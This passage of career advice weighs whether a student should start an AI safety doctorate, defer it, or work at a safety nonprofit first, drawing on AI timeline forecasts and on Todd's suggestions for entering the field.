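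Delay also has a practical advantage in late 2026. The doctorate wouldn't begin for most of a year, and she could spend that time at the nonprofit. By next autumn she would know whether she liked the work, and much of the period in which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman researcher would have passed. If the professor let her postpone her place until 2028, she would know whether the 2027 forecast had come true before she had to decide. If no superhuman researcher had appeared by then, she would have good reason to give the most urgent forecasts less weight, though not to conclude that AGI was decades away.

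Leaving a doctorate early is harder than the table suggests. American universities often award a master's degree to students who leave partway, but she will already have one, so she would take away only her papers, skills and contacts. She might also stay because she had spent two years on it, or because her supervisor was counting on her, even if she would have advised a friend to leave. She can make leaving easier by choosing projects that are useful on their own after a year, such as her chatbot benchmark, and by agreeing beforehand to a placement at a safety organisation in her first or second summer.

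The length of the programme matters too. British doctorates often take three or four years and American ones four to six. If she began in autumn 2027, a three-year course would end in 2030, early enough to be useful in Todd's second scenario. A six-year course would end in 2033, when that scenario might already be over.

For a classmate without an offer from a safety organisation, Todd suggests a short introductory course, conversations with people at several organisations, a piece of work to show employers, and many applications for jobs and fellowships. He thinks some people can move into AI safety within about three months. Anyone who gets no offers could spend a year or two learning a useful skill at a start-up, in government or on another cause, and then try again. A doctorate takes longer than any of these, so it makes most sense for someone who wants to lead research, has a good supervisor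 and would do useful work before graduating.

Before replying, the student should therefore ask the professor whether she can defer her place, how soon she could publish something on deception, and whether she could return after a leave of absence. She should ask the nonprofit whether it would take her for nine months and whether it expects to hire junior testers in 2029.
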